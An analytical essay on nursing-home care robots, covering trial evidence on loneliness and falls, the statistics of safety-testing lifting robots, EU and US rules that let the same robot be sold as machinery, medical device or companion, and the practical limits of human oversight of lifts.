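In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) assigned 73 lonely older people living alone in and around Tokyo to four weeks with a talking robot or to a control group that received no service. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points more with the robot, on a scale from 20 to 80. The trial's planners had assumed that a difference of 7 points would be meaningful, but even the upper end of the confidence interval was only 5.9.

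Trained human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies. The trial is therefore evidence that lonely people benefit when a person answers them through a robot. Citing it as evidence for a robot that runs on a language model would be a mistake.

Comparisons can also show that a robot's body adds little. In one study that Qiu and colleagues describe, people in dementia care talked to a smart speaker, a face on a tablet or a physical robot. They were highly engaged with all three, but found the robot harder to use because they had to remember its name to wake it.

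### Monitoring and falls

Monitoring systems have produced a more striking result, although with cameras rather than robots. In *Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls*, Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues (2025) randomised 213 residents of three French nursing homes. In one group, a camera system monitored the bedroom from 8 p.m. to 7 a.m. and messaged staff when it detected a fall. A geriatrician could then review the images and adjust the resident's care plan. Over 12 months, residents with cameras had an average of 0.24 serious falls each, compared with 0.49 for the others.

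There are reasons to doubt that the cameras halved serious falls. Everyone knew who had one, and Sawadogo and colleagues suspect that staff who distrusted the system recorded falls more diligently in the group without cameras. The timing fits that suspicion, since the camera group had 18 fewer falls at night but 43 fewer in the mornings and afternoons, when the cameras were mostly off. Better care plans could explain part of the daytime difference.

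The published rates also divide the falls by everyone who entered the trial, although 31 people in the camera group and 18 in the group without cameras left early, mostly because they died. People who die early have less time to fall, so this method lowers the rate more in the camera group, which lost more people. Dividing by those who finished gives 1.5 falls of any kind per resident with cameras and 1.9 without, instead of the published 1.1 and 1.6.

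Alerts help only if somebody is free to respond, and other alert systems have done less well. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* (2025) reports that alerts alone did not significantly reduce falls in long-term care, and cites a randomised hospital trial in which bed alarms made no significant difference either.

Even the count of falls is less reliable than it seems. Hospital fall rates rest largely on staff incident reports, which researchers rarely check against objective data, according to *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026).

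### How many transfers without a fall?

Evidence on lifting robots is weaker still. Kim and Jeon considered only robots with a social function, and the tests of lifting devices described above measured strain on caregivers. Those tests do not show how often a resident would fall, which is what caregivers fear most.

To be fairly sure that its robot drops a resident less than once in 10,000 transfers, the example home would need a test of at least about 30,000 transfers without a fall. If the true fall rate is p, the chance of completing n transfers without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the rate for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An upper limit of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires n ≈ 30,000.

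| Transfers without a fall | 95% upper limit on the fall rate | Time in the example home | Time in ten such homes | Falls a year in one home at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 19 days | 2 days | 58 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 188 days | 19 days | 5.8 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 5 years | 188 days | 0.6 |

A single fall during the 30,000 transfers raises the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. The home would then need 109 more days without another fall, for a total of about 47,400 transfers, to bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000.

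A robot that passed this test could still cause nearly six falls a year in the example home. Residents without cameras in the French trial fell 1.58 times a year on average, which would come to about 63 falls a year in a home of 40, so six would be a sizeable share.

Whether six is acceptable depends on how many residents fall when staff move them by hand, and finding that out takes a controlled comparison. Falls during transfers are rare, so the comparison has to be large. If one resident falls in every 10,000 manual transfers and the robot halves that rate, researchers would need roughly 470,000 transfers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take eight homes like the example home in each group for a year. Researchers could learn something sooner by also counting more common events, such as skin tears and transfers that staff had to abort.

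All these figures depend on the assumption that each transfer is an independent test. In the example home, however, the 30,000 transfers involve only 40 people, each lifted 750 times. If a robot copes well with a resident's weight and stiffness on Monday, it will probably cope on Tuesday, so the second lift adds less information than the first.

Suppose, for example, that the robot is perfectly safe for 98% of people but drops the other 2%, perhaps those who have sudden spasms, once in every 200 transfers. On average, it drops someone once in 10,000 transfers. If the risk were the same for everybody, the chance of 30,000 transfers without a fall would be only 5%. With the risk concentrated in a few people, it would be 45% in the example home, mainly because there is a good chance that none of the 40 residents has spasms.

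Testing in ten homes with 400 residents in total would cut that 45% to 8% for the same number of transfers. A developer should therefore recruit more residents, including those who are hardest to lift, before running the test for longer.

People in the same home also tend to have similar results, since they share staff, routines and equipment. Researchers measure this similarity with an intracluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 if sharing a home makes no difference and 1 if everyone in a home has the same result. With m people per home, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For staff ratings of agitation, Moyle and colleagues found a ρ of 0.068. With about 15 residents per home, their sample of 415 provided roughly as much information on agitation as 214 people from separate homes would have.

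### After release

Some harms are too rare or too slow to appear in any trial of affordable size, so monitoring has to continue once the robot is in ordinary use. Follow-up can also show how staff actually use a machine. For *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* (2021), observers recorded staff activities minute by minute in two nursing facilities that had used wearable lifting aids for more than two years. Staff wore the aids mostly for transfers and toileting, especially during the morning rush, when particular people were assigned to wear them.

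The broadest evidence comes from Japan, where Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and again in 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. Homes that adopted more robots, especially monitoring robots, used fewer restraints, had fewer bed sores and kept their staff longer. According to a Cato Institute brief on the research, doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 people in an average home. But robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls.

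Robots were not randomly assigned to homes, so other differences between the homes may explain the results. A well-run home may both buy sensors and prevent bed sores, and a home that buys walking robots may have more residents who can walk and therefore fall. The association with falls still helps researchers decide what to test next. A survey of residents' satisfaction would probably have missed it.

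Follow-up can't replace the earlier steps. Once every room has a robot, there is no group of residents without one for comparison, and residents discover faults by being hurt by them.

### When the software changes

Evidence about a robot applies to the version that was tested. Qiu and colleagues warn that many care robots depend on commercial models whose behaviour may vary with the version, the developer's instructions and the place of use. A supplier can replace the model overnight without changing how the robot looks.

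The day-care robot's jump in usability shows how much new software can change the performance of the same machine. An update that makes a lifting robot smoother with most residents could also make it slower to react when one of them slips. The 30,000 earlier transfers would not reveal this, because the robot made them with the old software.

Frequent updates make the target much harder to reach. If the manufacturer changed the lifting software every 30 days, the example home would complete only 4,800 transfers on each version. Even with no falls, the upper limit on the fall rate would never drop below about 1 in 1,600, however many years the home used the robot. Ten homes together would reach the 1 in 10,000 target after about 19 days, but they would have to start again when the next update arrived 11 days later.

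The tests repeated after an update should depend on what the update can affect, because repeating every test after every change would be impractical and would discourage manufacturers from fixing faults. New wording for a reminder cannot cause a robot to drop someone if the speech and movement software are truly separate. After a change to how the robot grips or balances, it should go through bench tests again, including the earlier test cases and any past failures, and then a limited number of supervised transfers.

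To test conversation, developers can put the same few thousand questions to the old and new versions and have clinicians read the answers that differ. This testing requires a record of when each version was running. Qiu and colleagues recommend documenting the model version, the instructions and the information sources for every study.

### Can exhausted staff wait?

Trials can take years, and care workers are getting hurt now. The French camera trial ran from 2012 to 2017, and its results came out in 2025. *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device introducing direct touch* (2025) cites a finding that 84.2% of caregivers have had low back pain. Residents may suffer too. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, reports the argument that robots could reduce neglect, and even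 abuse, by easing caregivers' fatigue. If a robot does prevent injuries, some people will be hurt during testing whom it would have protected, though we can't identify them.

This objection would be stronger if the relief were certain. Caregivers in Jung and colleagues' study strained their backs less but spent three times as long on each transfer, and a home that is short of five or six people may not have the time. For night-time monitoring, *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?* (2026) notes that research on direct workforce effects is largely missing. Leineweber and colleagues also report the opposite worry, that care will get worse if homes give robots tasks they can't yet do well. A manager can't know which of these will happen in her care home without a test.

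Not every robot needs the same test. A corridor robot that carries clean linen can do limited harm, so a few weeks of logs on collisions, blocked doors and late deliveries would probably be enough. If it carries medicines, somebody should also check that they reach the right ward. A companion robot that hums and rolls up to people might reasonably go into use after a small study, as long as nobody claims that it treats depression. If its maker does claim that, the robot needs a randomised comparison with usual care, and preferably also with a cheap toy.

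Clinicians need to check the answers of a robot that gives health information before any patient hears them. This check is quick because it involves no patients. A robot that lifts people should go through every step of testing.

Scaling the evidence in this way has a weakness, because somebody has to judge how risky a robot is, and both the company selling it and the short-staffed home that wants it have reasons to judge the risk low. Legal thresholds only partly reflect a robot's risk.

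Testing lifting robots need not cause a long delay if homes work together. Ten homes could do the minimum safety test in under three weeks, and in a few months they could include many more residents who are difficult to lift. The controlled comparison would require 16 homes for a year, or somewhat more to allow for similarities among residents. Moyle and colleagues recruited 28 homes and finished in 11 months, though each resident had only ten weeks of sessions.

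Few manufacturers could supply every home at once. If the homes on the waiting list drew lots for the order of delivery, those still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and the trial would not lengthen the average wait.

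## How care robots are sold without clinical evidence

The law usually does not require a manufacturer to run a clinical trial before selling a lifting robot. In both the European Union and the United States, the evidence a company needs depends mainly on the intended purpose it states for the robot. If that purpose is medical, the robot is a medical device and the company may have to produce evidence about patients. Otherwise, the company has to make the robot safe as a machine, but no authority checks whether it helps anyone.

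The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, covers products that manufacturers intend for diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease, injury or disability. The intended purpose is the one stated on the label, in the instructions and in the advertising, as Ebers (2024) explains in *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*. This purpose also helps determine the device's class, from I for the lowest risk through IIa and IIb to III. Most class I manufacturers certify their own products. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must check the manufacturer's work.

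American law also defines a medical device by its intended use, including products meant to affect the body's structure or function. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into classes I, II and III.

### One robot, three descriptions

Suppose a company builds a wheeled robot with two padded arms and a speaker. It can lift a resident out of bed, steady her while she stands or walks, and chat with her as it helps. The company could sell this robot, with the same motors, software and risk of dropping someone, as a lifting aid that reduces strain on caregivers' backs, a rehabilitation device that helps people walk again after a stroke, or a companion that encourages residents to get up and about.

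| Description | EU rules | Evidence about patients, EU | US rules | Evidence about patients, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting aid | Machinery rules, or medical device rules (probably class I) if the company says the robot alleviates disability | None as machinery; as a class I device, a clinical evaluation that the company does itself | Patient lift, class I or II | Usually none before sale |
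| Rehabilitation device | Medical device rules, probably class IIa or higher, and later the AI Act's high-risk rules | Clinical evaluation that a notified body checks | Medical device | From none to clinical testing, depending on the type |
| Companion | Machinery rules and a few AI Act duties | None | Wellness policy if low-risk, otherwise device rules | None under the wellness policy |

### Sold as a lifting aid

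A robot designed to reduce strain on caregivers' backs has no medical purpose, so EU law regulates it as machinery. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The manufacturer has to identify the hazards, design them out or guard against them, warn users about any that remain, and document all of this. It then puts the CE mark on the robot to declare that the robot meets EU rules. Medical devices also carry the CE mark, so a care home manager can't tell from the mark alone whether anyone has assessed the robot with patients.

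For most machines, the manufacturer does this work without an outside check. One exception is a machine whose safety depends on "self-evolving" behaviour from machine learning. A product that replays fixed movements, as the laboratory robot AIREC does, might not count as self-evolving.

Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following a standard. The main one for care robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry people, but not robots that are medical devices.

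In mid-2026, the final draft of the second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics*, was awaiting approval. It extends the standard to service robots in general. The testing company Intertek was already advertising a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, but ISO's catalogue still listed the 2014 edition as the published one.

ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier version of the new text, gives a good idea of what machinery tests involve. It covers batteries, noise, electromagnetic interference, tipping over with a load, collisions, physical contact and the robot's autonomous decisions, with a short part on mental stress. For wearable robots, it also covers injuries from pushing a joint beyond its range. For most of these hazards, the draft sets out how to design the robot, what safeguards to add, what to tell users and how to verify the result.

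Engineering tests of care robots don't measure how residents fare with the robot, and machinery rules don't require the manufacturer to find out. Under medical device law, a manufacturer may accept some risk if the benefit to patients outweighs it, so it has to show a benefit. Machinery rules aim only to reduce risk, so a safe lift would meet them even if it were useless.

The standard has gaps even on physical safety. ISO noted in 2014 that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for collisions. The 2024 draft contains no requirements for transporting people with service robots. If carrying a resident from bed to chair counts as transport, the new edition might not cover the robot's most dangerous task.

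The company could instead say that the robot alleviates the resident's disability, and many hoists are sold as medical devices on that basis. The robot would then probably be in class I. The company would have to evaluate the clinical evidence, but no notified body would read the evaluation before the robot went on sale.

In the United States, patient lifts are medical devices but receive little scrutiny. FDA's *Product Classification* puts mains-powered lifts in class II and exempts them from premarket notification, in which a company shows the agency that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Non-AC-powered patient lift*, puts battery, hydraulic and mechanical lifts in class I and also exempts them. Under *Powered patient transfer device*, it puts stretchers that slide a moving band under the patient in class II and exempts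 them too.

Manufacturers of exempt mains-powered lifts can start selling without showing the FDA any evidence, though they must still follow good manufacturing practice. The FDA's entries for mains-powered and battery lifts date from 1980, and the one for battery lifts describes straps and a sling. A caregiver operating this kind of hoist can stop when the resident winces.

A company loses the exemption if its device works by a fundamentally different technology from the lifts already on the market. A robot that picks people up in its arms, using movements it has learned, arguably does. But the company makes that judgement first, and it has an obvious reason to decide that its robot still qualifies.

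### Sold as a rehabilitation device

Once the company says the robot helps people walk again after a stroke, it is selling a medical device in both places. In the EU, the robot would probably be in class IIa or higher, because it is powered and acts on the patient's body as treatment.

The company then needs a clinical evaluation that will satisfy a notified body. Under Article 61 of the Medical Device Regulation, it must plan how to gather clinical data, assess whether the robot is safe and performs as claimed, weigh the benefits against the side effects, and keep the assessment up to date after sales begin. This is the only EU route in which an outside assessor reliably reviews evidence about patients.

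An evaluation doesn't have to include a new trial, however, because the regulation generally requires new clinical investigations only for implants and class III devices. The company may rely on published studies of an equivalent device. It can even use bench tests and other non-clinical data if it justifies why clinical data would not be appropriate. No rule sets a number of transfers to test or requires a comparison with ordinary care. The evidence for class IIa robots will therefore range from good trials to a literature review.

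Medical device rules handle software updates better than the other two routes. Ebers reports that notified bodies don't certify systems that keep learning after sale, so the manufacturer has to freeze the software. A later change that significantly affects safety or performance requires a new assessment. Some lawyers have proposed agreeing on a list of permitted changes in advance. Ebers warns that small permitted changes can add up, and proposes regular audits as well.

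In the United States, a product is also a medical device if the company claims it restores a function impaired by disease. How much evidence the company needs depends on which existing category the robot fits. Federal regulations put powered exoskeletons for weak or paralysed legs in class II and require clinical testing, while powered exercise equipment for redeveloping muscles is in class I and exempt from premarket notification. Our robot steadies people from outside, so it doesn't fit either category neatly, and the company would prefer the exercise equipment category because of the exemption.

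### Sold as a companion

European medical device rules no longer apply to a care robot if its maker drops any mention of strokes, back problems and lifting, and says that the robot keeps residents company. Machinery rules still apply because the robot has motors, so the maker must prevent crushed fingers and collisions. The maker does not need evidence that residents feel less lonely.

In the United States, a care robot company would look to the FDA's *General Wellness* guidance, revised on 6 January 2026. The FDA does not intend to check whether a low-risk wellness product is a medical device or whether it meets device rules. The policy covers only products that are intended solely for general wellness and pose little risk. The FDA adds that being covered doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

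A company may say that its product promotes relaxation or improves concentration, but not that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. The FDA accepts, for example, the claim that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". A buyer in a nursing home could easily mistake that for a claim that the product treats anxiety.

The risk test is stricter because it concerns the product itself. A product fails if it is implanted, pierces the skin, or uses technology that could endanger people without specific controls. The FDA also recommends checking whether the agency actively regulates similar products. A tabletop robot that chats would pass. Our robot probably wouldn't, regardless of its marketing claims, because its arms can lift an adult. But it might then count as a patient lift, and patient lifts are exempt from premarket notification.

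### Can a company choose its words?

The FDA's risk test limits what manufacturers can achieve by labeling a product non-medical, but European courts have been less clear about what such labels can do. Ebers writes that more and more manufacturers use them to avoid the Medical Device Regulation. His example is products for the care of older people that supposedly don't diagnose or cure anything.

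The EU's Court of Justice addressed the definition on 2 July 2026, in case C-427/24. A fair-competition association had sued a distributor for selling blank patient-identification wristbands to a German nursing service without checking for a CE mark. The manufacturer's advertising described how such wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient, and quoted statistics on medical errors.

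According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the court held that a product is a medical device only if the manufacturer's own statements about its use indicate a medical purpose and the product can objectively serve one. The blank wristbands met neither condition. They identified people, as a name badge would, and general statements about patient safety did not make them medical devices.

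The ruling clearly stops companies from gaining medical status for a product by advertising, but it is harder to say whether it stops them from shedding that status. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes that removing medical language from a product that meets the definition will not take it outside the regulation. Bird & Bird, another law firm, warns in *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device?* that companies can't escape the regulation by calling a product an administrative tool if it supports diagnosis, monitoring or treatment decisions.

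That conclusion doesn't follow easily from a test with two conditions. If a device needs both a stated medical purpose and a medical ability, a robot seems to fail the first condition when the company states no medical purpose, whatever the robot can do. The court did not have to decide such a case, because the wristbands had no medical ability.

Courts would still have two ways to stop evasion. According to Osborne Clarke, the ruling requires them to read the manufacturer's statements as a customer would. If the companion's brochure shows a man taking his first steps after a stroke, small print denying any medical use may not help the company. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in an earlier case about Active Two, a system for recording brain activity, holding that a manufacturer's limits on a product's use must be understandable and not arbitrary. Otherwise, courts go by the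 product's objective purpose. Ebers, writing before the July ruling, thought it uncertain whether the EU court would follow.

Lawmakers could settle the question but have not yet done so. The European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation in December 2025, and at the end of July 2026 Osborne Clarke still described draft revisions as pending. The revisions it mentions concern importers and distributors and do not change the definition of a device. Separate work on making classification more predictable may prevent court disputes over some borderline products.

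### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight, but for AI in medical devices it builds on the same classification. A device counts as high-risk only if a third party has to assess it, which in practice means class IIa or higher. Ebers points out that the Act therefore leaves out robots that chat with older people every day, apart from some transparency duties.

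A companion robot that reads emotions from faces or voices is an exception, because the Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses. Such a robot could have to comply whether or not its purpose is medical.

These duties will come later than planned. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the timetable after amendments that came into force in July:

- High-risk systems that the Act lists by use, often called stand-alone systems, have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later.
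- High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, has to comply from 2 August 2028.

The amendments also moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so far fewer of the Act's obligations apply to it. The Machinery Regulation will therefore set most of the rules for a lifting robot sold as machinery.

Finally, the amendments narrowed the term "safety component", and AI that serves as one can be high-risk. The AI must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance doesn't count. In our robot, a program that detects a resident slipping would be a safety component, but one that remembers how fast she likes to be raised would not. Orrick notes that AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger people, so the program that controls the arms should also count.

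As a result, a company that sells the robot for rehabilitation will have to meet the Act's high-risk rules from August 2028, but a company that sells the same robot for lifting may avoid most of them.

### How far did the American guidance go?

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance and its guidance on decision-support software. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers disagree about how much the revisions loosened the rules.

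Under American law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions, including that it must not analyse images or continuous signals, and that it must explain its recommendations well enough that the professional doesn't rely mainly on them. The FDA now also intends not to enforce device requirements for some software that fails these conditions, such as software that offers only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The FDA's examples include a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test, but a program that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours still needs review.

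A monitoring robot could fall on either side of this line. The FDA might not review its software if it used blood pressure from the morning round to give a nurse a long-term risk estimate, but software that monitored a resident continuously and warned of a crisis that night would need review. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so it would not apply if the robot gave the same advice to the resident's daughter.

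The FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 6 January, and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) to 7 January. Under the guidance, which had adopted international principles, developers were to show that the software's output has a real link to the condition, is calculated correctly, and is useful in the care of the intended patients. The last step closely resembles clinical validation. The guidance was never binding, so withdrawing it changed no legal duties, but developers lost an official description of good evidence.

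Gonzalez and Newberger write that the wellness guidance "greatly expanded" the range of products that can qualify, and they expect many more to reach the market without review. Their main example is blood pressure. The FDA had warned the wearables company WHOOP that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease, but the new guidance allows a wristband to show such estimates if the company sells it only for wellness and meets certain conditions. Sheppard Mullin calls the January changes a "significant shift", and Akin sees a tendency toward deregulation.

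Others see much less change. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* acknowledges more flexibility in places but says the updates are not "wholesale revisions". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift", though it discusses only the decision-support guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the wellness policy as "somewhat" expanded and notes that the policy doesn't specifically address products that use AI.

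The FDA has not changed its definition of a wellness product, but it now applies that definition to sensors it previously treated as medical. The effect on care robots is limited. A companion robot can now estimate a resident's heart rate or blood pressure and suggest that she see a professional, provided that it doesn't name a condition or call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect such unexplained advice to confuse people, and residents with dementia seem especially likely to be confused. The change hardly affects lifting robots, because the exemptions for lifts are much older.

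### Should purpose decide?

The best argument for purpose-based rules is that they keep simple aids cheap and available. Almost anything in a care home can affect health, so if that ability alone made a product medical, a tablet that plays soothing music might need a clinical evaluation. A trial costs about the same for a cheap toy cat as for the PARO seal, so a general duty to run trials would push the cheap toys off the market first. Moyle and colleagues' PARO trial gives little reason to think residents would benefit from losing them.

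Purpose-based rules also match the evidence required to the claims a company makes. A company that promises only companionship has no medical claim to prove. Gonzalez and Newberger worry that the FDA may now have put innovation ahead of patient safety, but they agree that it has at times been too conservative about low-risk software. They add that when smaller companies asked the agency about products like those of the big technology firms, it used to tell them that theirs were medical devices.

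The objection to letting companies define a robot's purpose is that they profit from wording that puts it under lighter rules. Buyers can also buy a robot for a medical purpose the company never stated. A manager who has read that robots calm people with dementia may buy a "companion" for that reason, and the company never has to make or test that claim. The Medical Device Regulation would do little to restrain her because, as Ebers notes, it leaves the duties of professional users to national law. He would apply basic rules and an outside audit to every robot and AI application in health care, to check at least that its claims are accurate and that it is safe and effective.

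Stricter policing of labels would catch evasive companies, but it would also burden makers of toy cats. It would not solve the main problem with lifting robots, which is that a company can honestly call its robot a lifting aid and still need little or no evidence about patients. The rules for lifts assume a hoist with a caregiver at the controls.

A narrower rule would depend on what the robot does as well as on its stated purpose. It could require clinical evidence for any robot that both bears a person's weight and decides its own movements, whatever the company says it is for. Ordinary hoists would stay exempt because a caregiver controls them, and so would a companion robot that only hums and rolls up to people. Companies would soon test this boundary. For example, a company could make a caregiver hold down a button throughout every lift and argue that she controls the robot, but the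 resident's safety would then depend on her letting go in time.

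## Human oversight and its limits

A caregiver who holds down a button throughout a lift and a manager who later reads the robot's log are both overseeing the robot. The caregiver might prevent an accident during the lift, and the manager might spot a problem in time to prevent a later one. Both need to see the relevant information, understand it, and have the time and authority to act on it.

### Four forms of oversight

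| Form of oversight | What the overseer must see | What she must know | What she needs time for | What she must have the power to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each act | The proposed act and the resident's present condition | What a wrong proposal looks like for this resident | A real check before every act | Refuse, and do the task another way |
| Watching and intervening | The robot and the resident throughout | Early signs of trouble, and what the stop control does | The whole act, with no other duties | Stop the robot at once and take over |
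| Supervising several robots remotely | Live video, readings and alerts from every robot | Which alerts are urgent, and who is in each room | Every alert, including those that arrive together | Halt any robot and send someone to the room |
| Reviewing records afterwards | What the robot did and what happened to the resident | What normal use looks like | Regular reading, soon enough to prevent a repeat | Change the settings, restrict the robot's use or withdraw it |

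Human approval works well for mistakes that are visible in advance. A care assistant at the bedside can see that the robot has come to the wrong resident or that the bed's wheels are unlocked. But if refusing means finding a colleague to help her lift by hand, and everyone is busy, she will nearly always approve the lift.

A remote supervisor sees less than someone in the room and can't touch the resident, so she depends on a colleague in the building who can reach the bed quickly. Reviewing records comes too late for a resident who is already hurt, but it can reveal patterns that nobody would notice from watching one lift, such as three residents bruising their left arms in a month. The reviewer would need the nursing notes to notice this pattern, because the robot's log might show three normal lifts.

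### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out similar conditions for high-risk systems. It is addressed mainly to the manufacturer, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors;
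- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Oversight measures have to fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build them in or specify what the care provider should do. The words "safe state" matter a great deal for a lifting robot, because stopping while it holds a resident in mid-air leaves the resident unsafe.

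Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as a care provider, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. Neither article sets a limit on how many robots one person may oversee or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches.

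Article 26 of the AI Act may never apply to the machines that most need an overseer. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, so the European Commission must write its technical requirements, including Article 14, into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lists the other provisions that will carry over, such as those on quality management and incident reporting, and Article 26 is not among them. A company that sells a lifting robot as machinery would therefore have to make oversight possible, but the AI Act would not require the nursing home to appoint a competent overseer. General workplace safety law would still require staff training. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission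 writes.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Suppose a robot works alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of someone's attention. The number of such robots that one person can supervise is about

(time alone + attention time) / attention time = (8 + 2) / 2 = 5.

This is a ceiling. It leaves the supervisor no spare time, and it assumes that the robots take turns.

If each of the five robots needs attention 20% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once 26% of the time. The chance that none needs attention at a given moment is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%.

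| Robots per supervisor | Average workload | Time when two or more need attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 4% |
| 3 | 60% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 18% |
| 5 | 100% | 26% |

In practice the overlap would probably be worse, because robots that have to wait form a queue, residents tend to want to get up at the same time, and a network fault can stop every robot at once.

The harm caused by a delay depends on the task. A delivery robot stuck behind a laundry trolley can wait ten minutes, so one supervisor for five delivery robots may be reasonable. A robot holding a resident can't be left waiting, so someone has to attend to the whole lift, and the formula gives one robot per supervisor.

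Watching every lift takes a lot of staff. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, studied an American senior living community whose assisted-living section had at least one caregiver for every ten residents, slightly better than usual. At that ratio, the example home would have four caregivers on duty for its 40 residents. If everyone gets up between 7 and 9 a.m. and each robot lift takes 5 minutes, watching the lifts would use 200 of the 480 caregiver minutes available. In a laboratory test, Korean caregivers needed 14.7 minutes per transfer with an electric lift. At that speed, 40 transfers would take 588 minutes, more than the four caregivers would have even if they did nothing else.

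### Why watching cannot stop a dropped patient

A resident whom a robot drops from 80 centimetres lands after 0.4 seconds, according to the free-fall formula √(2h/g), where h is the height and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. People who topple from standing take longer, around 0.7 seconds in laboratory falls, because they rotate on the way down.

In laboratory tests, people who are waiting for a light press a button about 0.2 to 0.25 seconds after it comes on. Responses in ordinary life are slower. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), a review of research on drivers, put braking time at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect the signal and 1.25 seconds or more for those who don't.

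| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Free fall from 50 centimetres | 0.32 seconds |
| Free fall from 80 centimetres | 0.40 seconds |
| Toppling from standing | 0.7 seconds |
| Pressing a button at an expected light | 0.2–0.25 seconds |
| Braking for an expected signal | 0.7 seconds |
| Braking for an unexpected signal | 1.25 seconds or more |

If a resident falls during a robotic lift, a caregiver with a finger already on the stop button and the reaction time of a laboratory volunteer would press it after the resident had fallen about 30 centimetres. A caregiver who had already watched many uneventful lifts that morning would not react until the resident had landed. Even an instant press would help little, because stopping the motors does not stop the fall.

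Supervision is still useful against slower harms. A caregiver can stop the robot when a resident grimaces, catches her foot on the bed rail, or starts to slide slowly. But caregivers can't be relied on to protect her from a sudden drop.

That protection has to come before the lift or from the machine. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a general version of this argument about software agents. It draws on Sheridan's engineering theory, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to sustain because attention drifts. Baum and colleagues would therefore move much of the effort to rules that people set beforehand, including when the machine must call a person, and to inspection afterwards.

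In a nursing home, a physiotherapist could list which residents the robot may lift, excluding those with sudden spasms. Before each lift, a care assistant could check that the resident is awake and willing, that the wheels are locked and that the arms are in the right place. The robot could then raise the resident five centimetres above the mattress and pause while the assistant checks again, so that if the grip fails, she lands on her bed.

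Baum and colleagues identify four places where such an arrangement can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The physiotherapist might forget to mention the spasms, the software might record her rule wrongly, the robot might lift an excluded resident anyway, or nobody might read the log that records the lift.

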